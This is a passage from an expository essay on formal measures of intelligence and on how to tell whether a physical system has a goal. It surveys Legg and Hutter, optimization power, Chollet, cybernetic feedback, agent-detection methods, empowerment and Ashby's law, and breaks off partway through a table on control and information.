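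A badly chosen reference machine can therefore bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum when a different machine is used for scoring. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can recover from a bad start, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it tries.

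Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the bad machines might still pass. In the example with one hundredth of the weight, the bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to simulate the ordinary one.

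The result means that the formula gives a different scale for each reference machine, and that mathematics alone doesn't determine which one is right. It doesn't show that using two ordinary programming languages as reference machines would lead to very different judgments about which agents are intelligent.

### Finite environments

An earlier paper, Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), shows the same weakness more simply. It describes a machine that computes one favoured environment when given the program "1" and requires every other program to start with a long row of zeros. The favoured environment gets half the weight, and with a long enough row of zeros, all the others together get less than a thousandth. If the favoured environment is noughts and crosses, an agent's "universal" intelligence depends almost entirely on how well it plays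 noughts and crosses.

Hibbard also questions whether simple environments should count for more. Solomonoff's theory treats programs as answers, and a shorter answer is better, other things being equal, but the intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer questions tend to be harder. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. (The exact cutoff must depend on the reference machine.) Legg and Hutter would reply that complexity is not the same as difficulty. An environment can be enormously complex and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

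Hibbard's alternative uses finite-state machines as environments. These have a fixed number of internal states and move between them according to the agent's actions. He sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of states and gives equal weight to all machines of the same size. The lower limit keeps a few tiny environments from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so larger ones can count as much as smaller ones, or more. Agents can also have more time in larger environments, where there is more to learn.

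But Hibbard proves that every agent gets the same score if no environment ever returns to an earlier state. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, the collection contains another that gives 0 and is otherwise identical. An agent reaches that state in the same way in both, and it never returns to use what it learned there. Averaged over all such pairs, a brilliant agent and a random one both get half the maximum score. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no search method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems.

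In such a collection, the past gives no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments where learning helps. Hibbard suggests using short programs in an ordinary language with numerical variables, because many of them respond smoothly to what the agent does, rather like the physical world. This makes the measure less universal than Legg and Hutter hoped, but I think it is the right direction, because any definition of this kind has to assume something about the world.

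### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a measure in 2008 that starts from a single outcome. One ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, and asks how probable it was, without the system, that things would turn out at least as well as they did. Optimization power is this probability expressed in bits:

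optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system brings about the best one, its optimization power is 10 bits. If it reaches only the fourth best, four outcomes are at least as good, so its optimization power is −log₂(4/1,024), or 8 bits. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so solving a scrambled one takes about 65 bits of optimization power if every position is equally likely.

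The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so reaching the best of 1,024 counts as 10 bits whether that outcome is far better than the second best or only slightly better. The measure also requires a probability for each outcome in the system's absence, which is clear for a cube but much less clear for an economic policy. Finally, we have to know what the system prefers, because a boulder gets several bits for rolling to the bottom of a valley if we decide that it prefers low ground.

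Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. MIRI later adopted this as a working definition in a post titled *What is Intelligence?*, the same title as Mitropolsky's. The post gives the example of two agents that are equally able to get what they want, though one needs far more resources. They have the same optimization power, but the one that uses fewer resources seems to act more intelligently.

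Legg and Hutter reject this step. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post on the blog Overcoming Bias made a similar objection. If a supercomputer thinks at the level of a third-grader and a phone thinks at the level of a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources, we would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. People ordinarily seem to use "intelligent" to describe what a system can do and "efficient" to describe how few resources it needs.

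The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the same discussion. He thought that simply dividing by resources made little sense because they are of many kinds. He suggested using a production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs, to see how much output rises when a single input changes. Yudkowsky answered that economists can usually rely on market prices to value inputs and outputs, but an intelligent system may have to judge the value of a hypothesis or a new drug for itself. He admitted that measuring improbability has its own problems.

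Another reason to doubt dividing by the number of tries is that it lowers the score of a longer search even when the method is the same. Someone who tries 1,024 options at random and keeps the best will typically get about 10 bits, and someone who tries a million will get about 20. The ratio falls from roughly 0.01 bits per try to 0.00002, which makes the second person look about 500 times less intelligent.

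### Search compared with blind search

A recent measure avoids that problem by comparing the costs of reaching the same outcome. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define the search efficiency of a living system as

search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of a random walk / cost of the organism's search)

The random walk is equally likely to take any of the available moves. Search efficiency is based on energy dissipated, so a score of 3 means the organism reaches its target with a thousandth of the energy blind search would need. An organism that does only as well as blind search scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

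Search efficiency is closely related to optimization power. Suppose that one option in 1,024 is good enough and that every try takes the same effort. Blind search with independent tries needs 1,024 of them on average. An organism that needs only 8 has a search efficiency of log₁₀ 128, or about 2.1. In bits, this is 7, which equals the 10 bits of optimization power minus log₂ 8, or 3 bits, for the tries. Search efficiency therefore subtracts the logarithm of the effort from optimization power instead of dividing by the effort, and blind search scores zero however hard the problem is.

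Chis-Ciure and Levin want to settle disputes about whether organisms without neurons can be called intelligent. An amoeba that follows a chemical trail to its food uses less energy than one that wanders until it bumps into some. In a stranger example, Levin's laboratory reported in 2019 that barium, which blocks the channels cells use to move potassium, makes a flatworm's head disintegrate within days. If the worm stays in the barium solution, it grows a new head that tolerates barium. Its ancestors had presumably never encountered such a solution, yet its cells somehow find a change in gene activity that works.

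The search efficiency in a case like this depends heavily on how one describes the problem. If the worm has to change the activity of the right five genes out of 20,000, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ possible sets. If its search takes as much effort as 1,000 random tries, the search efficiency is about 16. If only three genes matter, it falls to 9, although the worm has done the same thing. Blind search is also a very weak baseline. A search that changed genes at random but kept each change that helped might need a tiny fraction of the tries, and we wouldn't usually call it intelligent. A high score therefore shows that the worm isn't searching blindly, but the exact value depends at least as much on the model of the problem as on the worm.

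### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a programmer can build in the solution or train the system on enough data to acquire the skill.

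For a single task, the core of his formula is

generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the shortest solution that a system can't get from the training examples alone. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution the system has before training. Experience is the new information about the solution that the system receives during training. All three are ratios of shortest description lengths, so nobody can compute them exactly.

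Suppose two systems reach the same level at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, so a test of skill would rate them equal. The first starts with 0.1 of the solution and receives information worth another 0.2, so it scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second starts with 0.4 and needs information worth another 0.8 because it forgets much of what it receives, so it scores 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

Chollet's definition differs most clearly from Legg and Hutter's in the case of Ned Block's lookup-table machine. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds, so a table that gave the right action in a huge range of environments would be highly intelligent by their definition. For Chollet, the whole solution was in the table from the start, so its success shows the intelligence of whoever made it. Chollet's view seems closer to what people usually mean by intelligence, since we praise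 a student less for solving a problem once we learn that she had seen the answer.

Chollet's definition still requires tasks and a standard of success for each, so it is a definition by success at goals, but it also takes a good deal from definitions by compression and generalization. He chose the tasks and standards with people in mind. He doubted that a measure covering every possible environment would be meaningful, and he built a set of visual puzzles that rely only on ideas young children have, such as objects and counting.

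### A scale of better and worse

The main advantage of definitions by success is that we can use them to judge which of two systems is doing better. A camera scores higher than a chess program on mutual information, and a copying program scores higher on Choi's density than a program that multiplies. Once there is a goal, most of the camera's distinctions become irrelevant and a chess move becomes good or bad. Legg and Hutter also point out that their scale is absolute. An agent's universal intelligence doesn't depend on which other agents exist, whereas a person's IQ is relative to other people and would change if the population did.

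The scale depends on the weights, however, as does any ranking of agents over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that when all these environments count, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any two agents that act differently, some environment leads to the first point where their actions differ, then gives the maximum reward forever for one agent's choice and nothing for the other's. Another environment does the reverse, so neither agent can be at least as good everywhere.

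Definitions by prediction also provide a scale, since the Solomonoff loss ranks any two forecasters on the same data regardless of their goals. A defender of the goal account can say that predicting well is itself a goal. A defender of discrimination can reply that a forecaster, like a calculator, can be right without trying to be. Legg and Hutter's formula tends to support this reply, because it scores even agents that aren't trying to earn the reward. The need for a scale is therefore a good argument that intelligence requires a standard of success, but a much weaker argument that an intelligent system must pursue that standard itself.

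### Power, luck and a favourable environment

People often succeed for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million has achieved about 23 bits of optimization power by luck. A dictator can get a palace built where a more intelligent person without that power would be refused planning permission.

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" Whoever says yes gets the note. After a few rounds, any sensible person says yes every time, but the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice. The formula accounts for this by averaging over environments, with far more weight on those where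 a simple pattern continues than on those where it suddenly breaks. To check whether a lottery winner was just lucky, one can ask them to win ten more times.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of luck in an agent's design, though. In an environment that Leike and Hutter use for another purpose, the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to none. An agent has no evidence before that action, so its result depends on luck, and an agent that always starts with the same action gets the same result in every repetition. If such an environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent with a fixed first action scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Hibbard noticed a milder version, in which lucky early choices in a few simple environments count for more than good decisions in many difficult ones.

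To separate intelligence from power, the right experiment is to keep the body the same and change only the computational part, as McCarthy's phrase suggests. For example, one can run two robot control programs in the same robot on the same tasks, so that any difference in the results is due to the programs. Legg and Hutter's formula already makes this kind of comparison, because every agent in a given environment has the same actions to choose from. The method works poorly for systems that can't exchange bodies. We can't put an octopus's brain in control of a human hand, and even if we could, its failure there would prove little about its intelligence.

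Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, regard intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They attribute this disposition to an agent and its context together, because an agent that succeeds in one setting will generally stop succeeding if the setting changes. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when all three are combined. They conclude that intelligences are specific to tasks and that no single scale can compare them.

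The premise is convincing, but the conclusion about comparison is too strong. A battery can't light a bulb on its own, yet we can test two batteries in the same lamp and see which keeps it lit longer. The order may change in a different lamp, as it did for agents A and B when the weights changed, so a comparison has to specify the conditions. This is common in measurement. A car's fuel consumption depends on the road, for example, so regulators publish figures for a standard test drive.

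To measure intelligence this way, somebody would have to choose which goals and environments to test. MIRI suggests giving more weight to the ones that matter to us, so that doing science counts for more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system counts for more than success inside a black hole. This would be useful for comparing machines that people might want to use. It would be less fair to an octopus, which would do badly at most things we care about but can hunt crabs on the sea floor better than a person can.

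## What counts as a goal in a physical system

Legg and Hutter's formula scores a system by a standard that someone else has set. The goal account is stricter because it requires an intelligent system to pursue goals itself. To apply it, we need a way to tell whether a physical system has a goal.

Three simple systems can serve as test cases for a definition of a goal. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when it rises above 20. A ball rolls down the side of a valley and comes to rest at the bottom. A guided missile follows an aircraft and turns whenever the aircraft does. Most people would probably say that the missile has a goal in some sense, that the ball has none, and that the thermostat could be counted either way.

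### Feedback that corrects error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose a respectable scientific concept by defining it through behaviour. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to reduce the gap between the present state and a goal.

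"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the object uses signals from the goal to reduce its remaining error. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose in this sense. A clock does not, because its orderly motion leads to no particular final state, and neither does a gun, because it can just as well be fired at random.

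Negative feedback can fail in a characteristic way. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, receives a stronger signal in the opposite direction, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with a diseased cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as it brings a glass of water towards the mouth. (The patients are still trying to drink, so a system can have a goal that it doesn't reach.)

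The missile passes this test, and so does the thermostat, which the essay doesn't mention. The ball would presumably fail because its behaviour is passive, like that of a thrown object, whose energy comes from outside. That isn't a very good reason, since a ball on a hillside has stored energy much as a wound spring has. The physics makes matters worse. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the sideways force on the ball is proportional to its distance from the lowest point:

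force = −k × distance

An engineer could program the same rule into a motor that returns a machine part to its set position, and everyone would call that negative feedback.

A better reason for excluding the ball is that the thermostat has a separate signal that carries the error. If you cut the wire between the thermometer and the heater, the temperature stops affecting the heater, although both still work. The ball in the valley has no such wire. The signal also shows what the system controls. If you hold a candle under the thermostat, the heater stays off and the room gets cold, because the thermostat keeps its own thermometer, rather than the room, near 20 degrees. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs.

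The 1943 definition has trouble when the object a system pursues doesn't exist, as when a missile searches an empty sky and no aircraft sends it signals. One can fix this by measuring the error against a setting stored inside the system, like the thermostat's 20 degrees, but must then explain which internal states count as settings.

### Convergence on a small target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets this definition. So does a program that computes the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong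 answer if someone changed an important variable this way.

Many other systems fail the test. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit, and billiard balls come to rest somewhere else if someone moves one of them while they are rolling. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back a molecule that is already outside.

All three test systems meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system if the whole arrangement is counted: the room with the thermostat, the valley with the ball, and the aircraft with the missile. Flint deliberately counts the whole arrangement because some optimizing systems, such as a growing tree, have no separate part that does the optimizing. He compares looking for that part to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This is awkward for a definition of intelligence, which is supposed to describe the missile alone.

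The size of the target doesn't distinguish the ball from the thermostat either. Suppose the ball can start anywhere across a valley one kilometre wide and always settles within a one-metre strip at the bottom. Its range of possible positions shrinks by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. A thermostat that brings a room from anywhere between 0 and 40 degrees to within half a degree of 20 shrinks the range of temperatures by a factor of 40, or 5.3 bits. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", because people are interested in optimization that is unusual or impressive.

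Flint compares optimizing systems in two better ways, by their robustness and their retargetability. Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can overcome. A barrier halfway down the slope stops the ball for good, but a robot built to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over, as Romeo climbs the wall in William James's example. A system is retargetable if a very small change to it gives it a different target. Turning a dial changes the thermostat's target, and altering a few bits of memory could change the missile's, but moving the bottom of a valley requires reshaping the land.

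Retargetability isn't sufficient for having a goal, although it seems close to the ordinary idea of one because it shows that some small part of the system specifies the outcome. Moving a set of railway points by a few centimetres sends a runaway carriage into a different valley, but the carriage has no more of a goal than the ball has.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would switch to a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a purpose-built plug would, but the rock is not an agent because it wouldn't have been any bigger if the pipe had been wider.

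Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse can set off in either direction, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and lands on the opposite side. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

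If the mouse sets off to the left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese is. The experimenter can also put the cheese back where it was before and make the ice so slippery that the mouse lands on the wrong side three times out of four, which again makes going left the better choice.

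This method can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse gets the same amount of cheese wherever it lands. If it wanted only the cheese, changes to the ice will no longer affect its policy, which shows that reaching a particular square was just a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test on its own. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy no longer changes, but training would have produced a different one in a different environment. By this reasoning, a missile with a fixed steering rule also fails, since it would turn away from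 its target if someone reversed the controls. The ball fails too, but a marble in a marble run passes if we count the child who built the run as part of the system.

The reasoning that places the missile's goal in its engineers may be right, but it also applies to some animals. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs by 180 degrees. When he held a lure above them, they struck downwards, and they never learned to correct the mistake. By the same reasoning, the goal of catching flies would seem to belong to a frog only in combination with the evolution that produced it. One could instead say that adaptation comes in degrees, and that a frog adapts to many changes but not to rotated eyes.

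The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese and includes only the mouse's position, the method will identify the mouse's goal as being in a particular square. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice.

### Usefulness to an observer

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, a system has goals to the extent that we can usefully predict it by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance, and he called predicting a system from its physical make-up the physical stance. He didn't look for a hidden ingredient that only systems with goals have.

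Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, adopted this view in 2016 because John McCarthy's definition of intelligence relies on goals without defining them. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton defined a goal-seeking system as one that is more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than mechanisms. People living in a house do best to think of their thermostat as trying to keep the temperature steady, while a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wires. A pilot can predict what a missile will do by assuming that it is trying to hit the plane, without knowing anything about its circuits.

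Even a ball rolling down a slope might count as having a goal to someone who only wants to know where it will be tomorrow. Saying it "wants" to reach the bottom gives the right answer, but Newton's laws give the same answer and also predict the path and the speed.

On this view, there is "no observer-independent fact of the matter" about whether a system is an agent, as *grokking the intentional stance* puts it. A being that could calculate the movement of every atom could predict people without referring to goals, and it might conclude that people have none. Dennett replied that such a being would miss real patterns. For example, someone can order the same shares by telephone or by letter, and the two sets of movements have almost nothing in common except what the person wants.

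A physical definition of a goal can depend partly on the observer, just as speed depends on the frame of reference. But the definition has to specify the observer, including what the observer knows, wants to predict and can compute.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, specify such an observer. Theirs compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation gives a rule for how the system responds to each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds and updates them with Bayes's rule:

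P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. An agent heads for one of the four balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate.

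Suppose the triangle is already moving towards the red balloon and takes ten more steps straight at it. The agent explanation gives the red balloon a probability of 1/4 of being the goal. Averaged over all possible error rates, ten correct moves in a row have a probability of 1/11, so the total probability is 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. The device explanation doesn't specify in advance which move belongs to this situation, and it gives ten identical moves a probability of 1/286. The agent explanation therefore makes the moves 6.5 times as probable as the device explanation does, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 87 per cent.

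A ball rolling straight towards the balloon would get the same 87 per cent. An observer who knew that moving objects tend to keep moving would have used the device explanation to predict the ten identical steps much more confidently. The result therefore depends on how much physics the observer knows.

The runs mostly came out as one would expect. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times as good as the agent explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as good. The agent explanation was almost 100,000 times as good when the triangle took a clumsy route of 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of the shortest route of 36, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. After 100 random moves, the observer was 92 per cent sure that the triangle was a device, but it had only these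 two explanations to choose from, and neither predicted the moves well.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because its mechanism ("heat the room when it is too cold") is about as simple to describe as its goal ("keep the room at 20 degrees"). The clearest agents have complicated mechanisms and simple goals. For example, the neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo contains a huge list of numbers, but its goal of winning can be stated in a few words. The guided missile also has a complicated mechanism and a simple goal.

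Devices are hard to distinguish from agents if the observer counts every possible program as a device. Some programs consist of a general planning method plus a goal, so a device explanation can imitate any agent explanation by adding a description of the planner, which has a fixed length. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length. Kenton and colleagues raise two other objections. First, if the system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, no explanation can be much shorter than the choice itself. Second, the comparison is based only on what a system actually does, so it may misclassify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

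*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) extends the comparison by testing it in more complex environments and examining a policy's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with the beliefs and goals of a rational agent, rather than comparing predictions. They also point out that a system that only updates its beliefs is not an agent, which would exclude a program that only forecasts the weather.

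### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. One starts by choosing a variable that might be a decision, such as whether a mouse goes left or right, and a utility function that it might serve, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success, one works out the behaviour that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, this behaviour has the form

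P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β = 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β rises, it chooses the better action more reliably. The next step is to find the β that best predicts what the mouse does and compare this prediction with a random guess.

Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model loses an average of 0.72 bits per choice, while a random guess loses 1 bit, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. (In the natural logarithms that MacDermott and colleagues use, the scores are 0.19 and 0.69.) A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the result is good or bad. Doubling all the utilities makes no difference, because halving β then gives the same behaviour.

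They tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blew the player towards it. As expected, the score fell towards zero as the player made more random moves. It also fell for a perfect player when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because an easier goal can be reached in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the player was trying to. But when the algorithm searched for whichever goal fitted best, the score stayed high, because the player always went to the nearest goal squares and appeared to be aiming for those in particular.

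A system scores zero for an outcome that it can't affect. The weather-forecasting program therefore has no goal-directedness towards the weather, as long as nobody acts on its forecasts in a way that changes the weather. But the program can score highly if the target is a match between the forecast and the weather. The score doesn't determine which target is the right one to examine.

Using the measure also requires assuming that the chosen variable is a decision. We could treat the direction a slowly rolling ball moves each second as its decision. The ball always moves downhill, so it scores 1 bit per second for the goal of getting lower, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A thermostat that always sets the heater correctly also scores 1 bit per decision. A missile that can steer in eight directions could score 3 bits, but only because it has more options. The measure is therefore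 better for comparing systems we already believe make decisions than for identifying which systems do.

MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one early action that leads them to different parts of the environment. The measure also can't always separate ends from means. If a decision affects next week only through tomorrow's state, the score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as the score for next week's. Kenton's experiments, which change the connections between variables, could tell ends and means apart.

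In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues applied a simpler idea to language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They separately tested the abilities that a task required, used the results to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task, and compared this estimate with its actual performance. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. The method measures how far a model pursues a goal it is given, so it doesn't show whether the model has goals of its own.

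### The objection that everything has a goal

Any behaviour is optimal under some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Under such a function, the rock in the pipe perfectly maximizes staying where it is, and a roulette ball that lands on 17 has achieved its goal of landing on 17. If this is enough to count as pursuing a goal, then every system pursues one and the goal account doesn't exclude anything.

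A goal is usually said to count only if it makes the system's behaviour shorter to describe. Suppose a system makes 100 moves, each in one of four directions. Listing them all takes 200 bits. If the system was heading for one of four balloons and 90 of its moves were the best available, naming the balloon takes 2 bits and listing the 10 mistakes takes about 60, so the goal saves almost 140 bits. This leaves out the map and the method for finding the best move, which are the same for every goal on the grid. A utility function made up to fit the moves has to contain the whole list, so it saves nothing and doesn't predict the next move.

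MacDermott and colleagues block made-up goals in another way, by measuring goal-directedness towards things other than the system's own actions. Any fixed policy gets the highest possible score for producing its own output, so they don't recommend scoring a language model with the text it writes as the target.

In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) argued that several short goals rarely explain the same behaviour equally well, and do so only when the problem has some symmetry. He called this the argument from cryptography, presumably because a long coded message rarely has two sensible solutions.

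These replies rule out the made-up goals but not the ball's supposed goal, which is both short and predictive. Ruling that out takes a further requirement, that the goal predict the system better, or more easily, than a description of its mechanism does. The ball then has no goal, because Newton's laws are short and predict more. The missile still has one for almost any human observer, and the thermostat is a borderline case. However, under this requirement, a system could in principle stop counting as having a goal once its mechanism was better understood. Kenton's definition is less vulnerable to this problem, because whether a system adapts doesn't depend on how well anyone understands it.

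### Goals from physics or information alone

If the laws of physics supplied a goal, nobody would have to choose one. In 2013 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour might come from a force that keeps a system's future options open. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, they defined it as

F = T ∇S(X, τ)

S is the entropy of the paths the system could follow from state X during the next τ seconds, and T sets the strength of the force. The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which S grows fastest, so the force pushes the system towards states with more varied futures.

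A simulated particle in a box moved to the centre, where no wall cuts off its paths. A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and balanced it, since an upright pole can easily move into many other positions. In another simulation, a disk used a smaller disk to free a third from a tube too narrow for the first to enter. Two disks in separate compartments moved in sync to pull down an object neither could reach alone. Wissner-Gross and Freer compared the two disk results to tool use and social cooperation.

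The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in *The New Yorker* that real objects don't behave like this. A pole hanging from a cart doesn't swing itself up. In the simulations, a computer had to explore the possible futures and apply the force, so Wissner-Gross and Freer had in effect chosen the goal and built a planner for it. Marcus and Davis also pointed out that intelligent creatures often don't want to keep their options open. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumber takes the grapes, and people who marry deliberately give up options.

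The physicist Hilbert Kappen found a mathematical problem, which is that the force disappears if time runs in steps and the random noise is the same everywhere. Each step then adds the same amount of entropy to the path. With 3 bits per step, a path of 100 steps has an entropy of 300 bits wherever it starts, so the gradient that would produce the force is zero. In this case, any effect has to come from walls and other obstacles, or from how one groups the paths.

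Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is a similar idea that makes no claim about forces. It measures how much a system's actions can affect what it will later sense:

empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor readings)

Empowerment takes the maximum over all the ways of choosing actions at random, whereas Hoel's effective information gives every state the same probability. If each action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results that the sensors can tell apart. For example, a robot might sense its position on a grid and, at each step, either move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In two steps it can reach 13 squares from the middle of a large room but only 6 from a corner, so its empowerment is 3.7 bits in the middle and 2.6 bits in the corner.

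A robot that tries to increase its empowerment will leave the corner even if no one has rewarded it for leaving. This could be sensible for a system that doesn't yet know what it will need, for the same reason that people like to have money and keys. But seeking empowerment doesn't tell us which systems have goals. A thermostat never acts to gain more control over the room, and a missile that tried to keep its options open would avoid its target, because hitting it would destroy the missile. Empowerment and causal entropy each describe one possible goal, and most things people call goals are different.

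Empowerment shows how closely control depends on telling things apart. If someone covers a robot's sensors so that they always give the same reading, its empowerment falls to zero, however powerful its motors are.

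## How much information a goal requires

A system that pursues a goal usually has to cope with disturbances, such as wind that pushes a missile off course or an open window in a heated room. Several theorems about control relate how well a system copes with disturbances to how well it tells them apart, so they connect the goal account with the discrimination account.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

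W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, stated the oldest of these theorems in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One of his examples is a press photographer who wants all his negatives to come out equally dense and sharp. If he photographs 20 kinds of scene that each need a different setting, his camera must have at least 20 settings. With only five, he will get at least four kinds of negative. As long as no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances,

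number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety", and summarized his law as "only variety can destroy variety". The condition that each disturbance needs its own response matters, because some responses work against many disturbances. A tortoise, for example, can protect itself from both a fox and a falling branch by pulling in its head.

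Twenty settings are no use to a photographer who can't see the scene. The law covers this too when we write it in terms of entropy:

H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; response)

The response can remove only as many bits of uncertainty as the information it shares with the disturbance. If the photographer chose his settings with a roulette wheel, the mutual information between settings and scenes would be zero, and his negatives would vary at least as much as the scenes.

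At the end of the book, Ashby suggested that what people call intellectual power may be the same as the power of appropriate selection. In his view, solving a problem is largely a matter of picking the right option from a range, such as one chess move out of thirty. When the options are equally likely, the size of the selection in bits equals its optimization power. Ashby also held that a system can select better than chance only because of information it has received. His view therefore requires both discrimination and a standard, since "appropriate" means appropriate for something.

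### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

Suppose a turntable is equally likely to face north, east, south or west, so its direction has an entropy of 2 bits. A controller can use a motor to turn it clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and must leave as little uncertainty as possible about its final direction.

| What the controller observes | What it does | Final direction | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
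| Nothing | Any turn | North, east, south or west | 2 bits |
| Whether the direction is one of north and east, or one of south and west | Turns by 180 degrees in the second case | North or east | 1 bit |
| The exact direction | Turns to north | North | 0 bits |

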